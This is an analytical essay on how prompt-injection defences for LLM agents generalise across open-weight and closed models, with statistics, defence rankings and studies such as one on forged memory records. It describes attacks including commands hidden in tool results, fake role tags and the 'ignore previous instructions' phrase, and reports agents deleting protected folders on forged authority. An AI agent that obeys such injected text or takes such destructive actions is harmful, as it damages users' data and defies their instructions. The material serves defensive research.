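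Separate studies of open and closed models can't show how the two differ unless they use the same attacks and scoring. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, using both single messages and longer conversations. Cisco (2026) covered closed models in another report, which notes that current standards call for adversarial testing without specifying the form of interaction. A difference between single-message and conversation results could therefore be mistaken for a difference between closed and open models.

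"Safer" can also refer to two properties. One is resistance to a given attack, which depends on the model and its filters. Publishing the weights of an unchanged model doesn't alter its response to the same input. The other is how much access the attacker has. An attacker targeting an assistant built on an open-weight backbone can practise on an identical copy, use its gradients to refine the attack, and make unlimited attempts without the operator noticing. A user who hosts the model can also undo its refusal training. A test that sends the same texts to both kinds of model measures only their resistance to those texts.

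### From small open-weight models to large closed ones

A defence that worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model may not add as much protection to a large closed model, even though the closed model may well resist more attacks. Under the search by Nasr and colleagues, spotlighting made almost no difference on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B or the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, but helped considerably on the closed GPT-5 Mini. A tester who expected the Llama result to hold for both closed models would have been right about Gemini 2.5 Pro but wrong about GPT-5 Mini.

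Attacks collected on an open-weight model can be just as misleading. After the second public competition, Gray Swan released 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. To avoid endangering commercial products, Gray Swan chose only attacks that had not transferred to any closed model, so the set is no use for testing a defence on those models. Because of this selection, the set also doesn't show that attacks on Qwen never transfer.

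Some findings extend beyond the small model. A successful attack on it refutes any claim that a defence works on every backbone. Experiments on a model's internals can also suggest an explanation that others then test through an interface. Ye and colleagues found that wording can override role tags in open-weight models, and Fisher then tested their explanation on the closed Claude Opus 5. He reports that it never obeyed a plain command in a tool result, but obeyed the same command in five of six trials when he disguised it with another model's role tags. This is consistent with part of the explanation, although six trials give only a rough rate.

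### From a closed service to the model beneath it

A low ASR on a closed service may reflect a robust model, a good filter or both, and the tester sees only the combined result. An ASR of 2% could come from a model that follows 2% of attacks and has no filter, or from a model that would follow 40% of attacks but has a filter that blocks 95% of those. If the provider then loosens that filter so that it blocks only 80% of them, ASR rises to 8% with the same model.

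This matters to a developer who adds their own defence. A new guard may seem useless because it mainly catches attacks that the provider's filter already stops. The same guard could help considerably on another platform that offers the model without that filter. The developer needs a separate test result for each service, even if both advertise the same snapshot.

Providers can separate the effect of the model from that of its filters by testing with the filters on and off, as Anthropic did for Claude for Chrome. Outside evaluators sometimes get the same access. CAISI used versions of the closed models without system-level safeguards to test their abilities, but it left the safeguards on for the hijacking tests, so its results don't show how well the same models resist hijacking without them.

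How a tester delivers the input can also change the result. Fisher found that models seemed more resistant when he pasted a whole conversation into a command-line program than when he sent it through the programming interface in separate roles. The pasted text looked like a document to analyse. A test in a chat window may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent using the same model will behave.

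### Choosing the main test bed

An open-weight model is the better starting point for research on how a defence works. Other researchers can run the same files, check the baseline and try attacks the original team didn't consider. They can also change one part at a time, such as the prompt format or precision, to see what the result depends on. The usual objection is that the chosen models are small and easier to attack than those in commercial products. Using a larger open-weight model partly answers this objection, but it costs more to run and still lacks a closed provider's training and filters.

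For a decision about a particular product, the tester should use the service and snapshot that the product will call. If that service is closed, attacks may rarely succeed even without the defence, so the defence may add little protection while still interrupting legitimate work. The tester cannot measure this on an open-weight substitute. However, the result may soon be out of date, and others can use saved prompts and replies to check the scoring but not to rerun the model.

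To support a published claim about more than one of these settings, researchers need to test both kinds of backbone, with a new attack search and an undefended baseline on each. If the defence fails on the closed service but works on the open-weight model, they can add a filter to the open-weight model or change its prompt format to see whether either explains the difference. If the defence works on both, the claim is supported by a stable test and by a product in use, though only for the models tested. Researchers who are proposing a new defence and have money for just one backbone would do better to choose the largest open-weight model they can afford to attack thoroughly, because others can then repeat the test and correct it.

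## Judging how far a result reaches

Testing a defence on several backbones shows how well it worked on those backbones. Predicting how well it will work on an untested one requires a further inference. Adding test prompts does little to support that inference, because each prompt gives more information about a backbone already in the sample.

### Thousands of prompts on two backbones

Suppose a team runs all 629 cases of *AgentDojo* on two backbone models, with and without a defence. The 2,516 runs give a fairly precise estimate of the defence's effect on each model, but they provide only two data points for predicting its effect on a third.

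A formula shows why. Let τ be the standard deviation of the defence's true effect from one backbone to another, and σ the random variation of a single case. With n cases on each of J randomly chosen backbones, the standard error of the average effect is

√( τ²/J + σ²/(J × n) ).

Adding cases shrinks only the second term. Suppose τ is 15 percentage points and the defence halves a baseline of 50%, which makes σ about 66 points if all runs are independent. Running 629 cases on each of two backbones then gives a standard error of 10.8 points. Ten times as many cases would lower it to 10.6, while two more backbones with 629 cases each would lower it to 7.6.

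### Intervals for tested models and predictions for new ones

Most published confidence intervals leave out τ. Bazinska and colleagues, for example, bootstrap the scores in b3 by repeatedly resampling the recorded results, recalculating the score each time and reporting the range. The range shows how precisely they measured each model on their list, which is what a developer choosing from that list needs, but it does not cover other models.

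A prediction for one new backbone has to include the differences between backbones. If the J measured effects have standard deviation s, the 95% prediction interval is

mean effect ± t × s × √(1 + 1/J),

where t comes from Student's distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the root represents the new backbone's own departure from the average, so the interval stays wide however many prompts the team runs. The formula assumes that the new backbone comes from the same population as the others and that effects follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

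The two kinds of interval differ greatly for the paraphrasing defence in Niloy and Rahaman's seven-model study. The defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 40 points on Llama-3.1-8B and raised it by 10 on Mistral-7B. These effects differ by 50 points, with a standard error of about 20 if the runs are independent. If the defence worked equally well on both backbones, a gap this large would occur only about once in 80 tries, so the two probably do respond differently. For a third backbone, the predicted effect is a 15-point reduction, the mean of the two results. With s at 35 points and t at 12.7, the prediction interval has a half-width of about 550 points. ASR can't change by more than 100 points in either direction, so the interval includes every possible effect.

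Even four backbones can give some evidence of how far a result reaches if the effects are similar. The table applies the formula to two defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, running a new search on each backbone.

| Defence | Reduction in ASR on four backbones (points) | Mean | Prediction for a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29, 26, 39, 32 | 31.5 | 12 to 51 |
| Spotlighting | 1, 28, 1, −3 | 6.8 | −44 to 58 |

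PIGuard's effects on the four backbones differ no more than we would expect by chance in samples of 80 cases, so its true effect may be the same on all four. Its prediction interval supports a cautious claim that PIGuard would also help on a similar fifth model. The interval for spotlighting includes both a large benefit and serious harm. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because two of the four backbones are versions of the same Llama model.

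### When a defence holds on every backbone tested

Sometimes a defence meets a team's pass mark, such as an ASR of at most 5%, on all J backbones tested. If it would fail on a share f of all backbones, the chance that it passes on J randomly drawn ones is (1 − f)^J. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives an upper bound on f of 1 − 0.05^(1/J), the same bound used for reused attacks.

| Backbones tested, all passing | Share on which the defence could still fail (95% bound) |
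|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 34 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

These bounds are weaker when the tested models are related. Suppose a team tests nine backbones, three sizes from each of three families, and models in a family always pass or fail together. The team then has only three independent results, and the bound rises from 28% to 63%.

Testers also choose models that are cheap, popular or easy to run, and no formula corrects for the ones they leave out. They may have good reasons to leave some out, such as when a model cannot finish the legitimate task in an agent test. But if they exclude all such models, the result doesn't apply to them. A random sample also can't include models that don't exist yet, which are the ones a developer is most likely to switch to.

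### The file-deletion study

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measures how often agents running on 29 models delete files because of a forged record in their memory. Each agent manages a workspace and has a tool that deletes files. One record in its memory says that a project folder must be preserved, and the forged one claims authority for a cleanup. Leong wrote 50 versions of the forged record and ran each one ten times per model, which left 14,294 valid runs. Leong added no defence, so the results are baselines.

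Averaged over the models, the deletion rate was 1.21% under the scoring rule Leong fixed in advance. If every run were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.99% to 1.34%. Resampling whole models instead gives 0.50% to 2.06%, which is 4.5 times as wide, because runs on the same model resemble each other and repeats of the same prompt are even more alike. For example, under this rule GPT-4.1-nano deleted the folder in all ten repeats of three prompts and in no repeats of the other 47 prompts. Leong warns that even the wider interval describes only the 29 models, which he chose because they were available.

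The scoring rule mattered far more than either interval suggests:

| What counts as a deletion | Mean rate | 95% interval, clustered by model | Models above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 0.5% to 2.1% | 4 of 29 |
| A call that covers the protected folder, including one on a folder above it | 12.9% | 6.6% to 20.1% | 13 of 29 |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | 11.4% to 29.9% | 16 of 29 |

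None of the 50 forged records named a folder, so the models had to choose one, and they usually chose the folder that contains the protected one. Under the first rule, this counts as leaving the files alone. On a real computer, deleting the outer folder and its contents would destroy the protected files, though Leong's tool only simulated deletion. The second rule seems closer to what users care about, but Leong chose it after seeing the data. The interval for the 12.9% figure is 13.5 points wide when clustered by model, but would be about one point wide if the runs were treated as independent.

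The choice of rule also changed which models looked safe. GPT-4.1-mini had a rate of 0% under the first rule and 41.4% under the second. A developer who used the first rule to find a resistant model could have picked one of the most vulnerable.

The study's second version, from October 2026, corrects the first, which had reported only the 1.21% figure. Leong now says nobody should cite the first version for its headline results. He also withdraws its claim that models recognised the forged authority and deleted the files anyway. That claim came from a keyword search that mostly matched phrases such as "no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim".

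Two faults in a related test on 15 models could affect any comparison of backbones. All 500 runs on GPT-5.5 failed with an error but were logged as refusals to delete. When Leong repeated them, GPT-5.5 still deleted nothing, so the error happened not to change the result. The other fault is harder to notice. In a follow-up with the same message format, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview never obeyed a forged record. This is not evidence of resistance, because it also carried out none of 50 deletions that the user had authorised. In another message format, it carried out 26 of the 50.

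Changing the message format also reversed which of two models had the higher deletion rate. On one set of prompts, the rate rose from 19.2% to 54.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and fell from 28.8% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. Testing several backbones in one message format therefore doesn't show whether the result holds in other formats.

Leong concludes that developers must validate prompt defences separately on each model, but his evidence for this is weaker than his evidence on baselines. The logs from his main comparison of defences across models are missing, and he no longer relies on that comparison. In a later test, prompt defences lowered the deletion rate from 100% to 1% on GPT-4.1-mini and brought it to 0% on three other models. An automated attacker then got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest defence within 50 attempts, while all 900 attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 failed. The two sets of attempts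 used different attacking models, and Claude models had resisted this kind of attack even without a defence. Leong works alone and has released no data, and nobody else has replicated the study.

Leong's test of external enforcement used fewer models, but its result applies more widely. A program outside the model checked every deletion against a permitted folder, and no file outside that folder disappeared in 1,350 trials with three models. We can expect the same on a fourth model because the code makes the decision, so Leong presents the trials as a check that the code works. That check was worthwhile because a simpler version of the code, which compared only the text of file paths, would have allowed all 34 attempts that used a link leading out of the folder. Within the permitted folder, malicious records still caused deletions in 31 of 42 trials, and that rate depends on the model.

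### Whether the order of defences survives

A developer may only need to know which defence works best, not how large its effect is. A ranking could carry over to a new backbone even if the percentages do not. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this. Its own defence, also called AttriGuard, asks the backbone for each decision twice, the second time with the tool results rewritten to keep the facts but remove the commands. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." If the backbone no longer proposes the tool call the second time, AttriGuard blocks the call, because the command in the text must have caused it.

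He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on four backbones, but they did not run any of the 13 defences they compared it with on all four. Ten ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The other three change the model's weights, and were tested only in the versions their developers had released, all of them Llama models. The table gives the ten defences' average ASR over four fixed attacks on *AgentDojo*.

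| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 0.3% | 10.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| IPIGuard | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| PI Detector | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| PromptGuard | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| DataSentinel | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Sandwiching | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | 14.1% |

The defences ranked in mostly the same order on both backbones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean the same order). CaMeL came first and spotlighting last on both. The main exception is MELON, which fell from second place on Gemini to seventh on Llama. It removed 98% of successful attacks on Gemini and only 32% on Llama, although the baseline attack success rates were almost equal.

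This may be because MELON blocks only tool calls that reappear in its second run. He and colleagues found that Llama's tool calls varied more from run to run, so an injected call may often have failed to reappear. They did not test this explanation. PIGuard and PromptArmor inspect the text itself, and each cut successful attacks by more than 90% on both backbones.

The two backbones also differ in which attacks work on them, despite their nearly equal baselines. The "ignore previous instructions" attack succeeded 1.5% of the time on Gemini and 11.3% on Llama, while two attacks that imitate a message from the user worked better on Gemini. He et al. suspect that developers have trained recent closed models on the well-known phrases. A different mix of attacks could therefore have changed the ranking on one backbone but not the other.

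The team also attacked some of the defences with an adaptive search that made up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. On Gemini, MELON had done best of the three rivals tested this way under the fixed attacks, but it did worst under the adaptive one, with an attack success rate of 82.0%, compared with 52.5% for PIGuard and 29.5% for PromptArmor. PromptArmor also did better than PIGuard on Llama, at 41.0% compared with 55.7%. AttriGuard did best on both models, at 6.6% on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, but its own developers ran the attack and used a stricter setting than in their main tests.

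The effect on utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, was less stable. IPIGuard, which plans the agent's tool calls in advance, raised utility from 57.6% to 73.9% on Gemini but lowered it from 59.8% to 57.6% on Llama. Part of the gain on Gemini came from tasks in which the undefended agent had stopped to ask the user for the current time. Meta-SecAlign raised utility on Llama from 59.8% to 78.3%, largely because its training corrected badly formed tool calls. A model that already writes its tool calls correctly would not benefit from that correction.

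These results come from two backbones and one benchmark. *PIArena* reports that defences which do well on some tasks fail on others, so the ranking could also change with the task. The evidence supports some confidence that the best and worst defences will rank similarly on another backbone, especially when the defence does not rely on the backbone's own behaviour. It gives little reason to trust that the order in the middle will stay the same.

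### A procedure for testing and reading results

The following steps apply to a team that is planning a test. A reader can also use them to check a published one.

1. Record exactly which model ran. Evertz and colleagues recommend giving the endpoint version, the commit in the file history or the date of access, together with the level of quantisation for an open-weight model. The same details are necessary for any guard model. Some providers also return a code that identifies the configuration behind a reply. Leong found that GPT-4.1 made the deletion call in 16 of 74 runs under one such code and in 1 of 126 under another, with the same name and the same test conditions.

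2. Measure the baseline on every backbone, with the same cases and in the same period as the defended runs. Count errors separately from failed attacks. Check that the agent can carry out the attacker's action when the user legitimately asks for it, since a zero otherwise means nothing.

3. Search for new attacks on each defended backbone, with the same budget each time, and run the attacks without the defence too. Fix the scoring rule before the search begins, and if a different rule later seems better, report both.

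4. Measure utility and running costs on every backbone, with and without attacks. Costs don't transfer reliably either. In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL used almost 11 times as many input tokens as the undefended agent on Gemini, but about four times as many on Llama.

5. Choose backbones that differ in developer, size and openness. Evertz and colleagues hold that claims across model sizes or families generally need experiments on them. Two sizes from one family help with a claim about that family. For a general claim, a model from another developer is usually worth more than a third size.

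6. Keep at least one backbone out of the design. The team tunes its prompts, thresholds and training settings on the other models, freezes the defence and then runs it on the reserved one. Attackers may still adapt to this backbone, but the defenders may not. If the defence fails and the team revises it, the reserved model has become part of the design and the team needs another. Nothing else should change at this point. Leong fixed a new set of prompts and an analysis plan before one of his tests, but he also switched to a stricter system prompt, so the lower deletion rate could not show what the new prompts had done.

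7. Match the claim to the evidence. Report the effect on each backbone, not just the average, and name the tested models wherever the claim appears, including the abstract. A claim about a family needs several of its members. A claim about LLM-based systems in general needs a varied sample and a reason to expect the defence to work the same way elsewhere, such as a rule in program code.

### Two recent defences

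*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) addresses requests that leave the details to a document, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". The agent has to read the bill to learn the amount, so a defence can't tell it to ignore the text. An attacker could add a request to the bill for a further payment, presented as a service charge. ARGUS records which texts influenced each proposed action and marks suspicious passages. It allows an action only if the remaining passages support it and the action stays within limits drawn from the user's request.

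On the paper's own benchmark of 320 attacks, ARGUS lowered the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, and it completed 87.5% of tasks without an attack. The test does well on several steps of the procedure because it has a baseline, reports utility and token use (24% higher), and includes an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

The weak point is that both the agent and the defence reportedly ran on GPT-4o-mini. With one backbone, s cannot be calculated, so there is no prediction interval. Even if the defence passes, the upper bound on the share of backbones where it fails is 95%. If the 320 attacks are independent, they put the ASR on that system between roughly 2% and 6%, but they provide no evidence about other systems. The result supports a system claim, but the paper's subtitle refers more broadly to "Defending LLM Agents".

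GPT-4o-mini serves as both the agent and the defence's model, so Weng and colleagues would need to change the agent while keeping the defence's model fixed, and then do the reverse. In *APEX*'s tests, where the defence also relies on a model's judgement, changing the defender model affected utility much more than ASR. If ARGUS behaves similarly, its 87.5% utility is the figure least likely to carry over to other models.

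*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls its defence "agent-agnostic". The defence inspects outside text before the agent reads it, using a library that starts with 24 detection routines. Some are scripts that need no model, and others prompt a language model for a one-line verdict. When an attack gets through, a language model writes a new routine. A program adds the new routine to the library only if the routine catches known attacks and does not flag harmless text.

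CAITLYN can fairly be called "agent-agnostic" in how it connects, because it can attach to any agent that lets other programs inspect its input. The protection it provides can still vary between agents, because the benefit of any guard also depends on the underlying model.

The defence was reportedly tested on nine backbones, far more than ARGUS, but on only one benchmark. If it passed on all nine and they were random draws, it could still fail on up to 28% of backbones. Passing on a tenth backbone would lower that figure only to 26%. A second benchmark would probably be more useful, because all nine results depend on the same attacks and tasks. The results also need to be compared with care, because Liang and colleagues put the malicious text into an agent's prompt when it had no reliable way to call tools, so not all agents received the attacks in the same way.

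CAITLYN is well suited to the sixth step. The team could let it write new routines from attacks on some backbones and then freeze the library. A new search for attacks on the remaining backbones would show whether the routines capture general features of injections or only the wording that worked on the first group.

### What wider testing costs

Each additional backbone takes time to set up, and the prompt format, tool calls and scoring all need checking. The number of runs also multiplies. The standard formula for surveys that sample in two stages gives the most efficient number of cases per backbone as

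n = (σ/τ) × √(cost of adding a backbone / cost of one case).

With the earlier values of 66 and 15 points, and set-up that takes as much effort as running 400 cases, n is about 88. The team could run 88 cases on each of four backbones with slightly less effort than running all 629 on each of two, and the standard error would fall from 10.8 to 8.3 points. This works only if attacks often succeed without the defence. If only 1% did, 88 cases would usually include at most one successful attack.

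Adaptive attacks take the most work to run, and the best defences take the longest to test because the search rarely ends early. On Gemini, AttriGuard withstood all 200 attempts in 57 of He and colleagues' 61 cases, or 11,400 failed attempts for one defence on one backbone. A team with a limited budget can start with quick fixed attacks on a varied set of backbones, and run the adaptive search only if the defence passes on all of them, using the most different of those backbones. *PIArena* provides attacks, defences and scoring through a common interface, so a team does not have to rebuild them for each comparison.

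Requiring tests on many backbones would favour large companies over small research groups, and some of the results would be out of date within months. It would also waste effort on new ideas that may fail on the first model. A thorough test of a new idea on one or two backbones is enough, provided that the authors claim no more than it shows. Evertz and colleagues accept that researchers can't always avoid a pitfall and ask them to discuss it when they can't. A developer who protects a single product also gains little from testing ten backbones and would do better to spend the money on testing the product's own model against stronger attacks.

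Broader testing is easiest to justify for a company that sells a guard for use with any model. Its customers will use the guard with models the company has never tried, and each customer would otherwise have to run the same tests.
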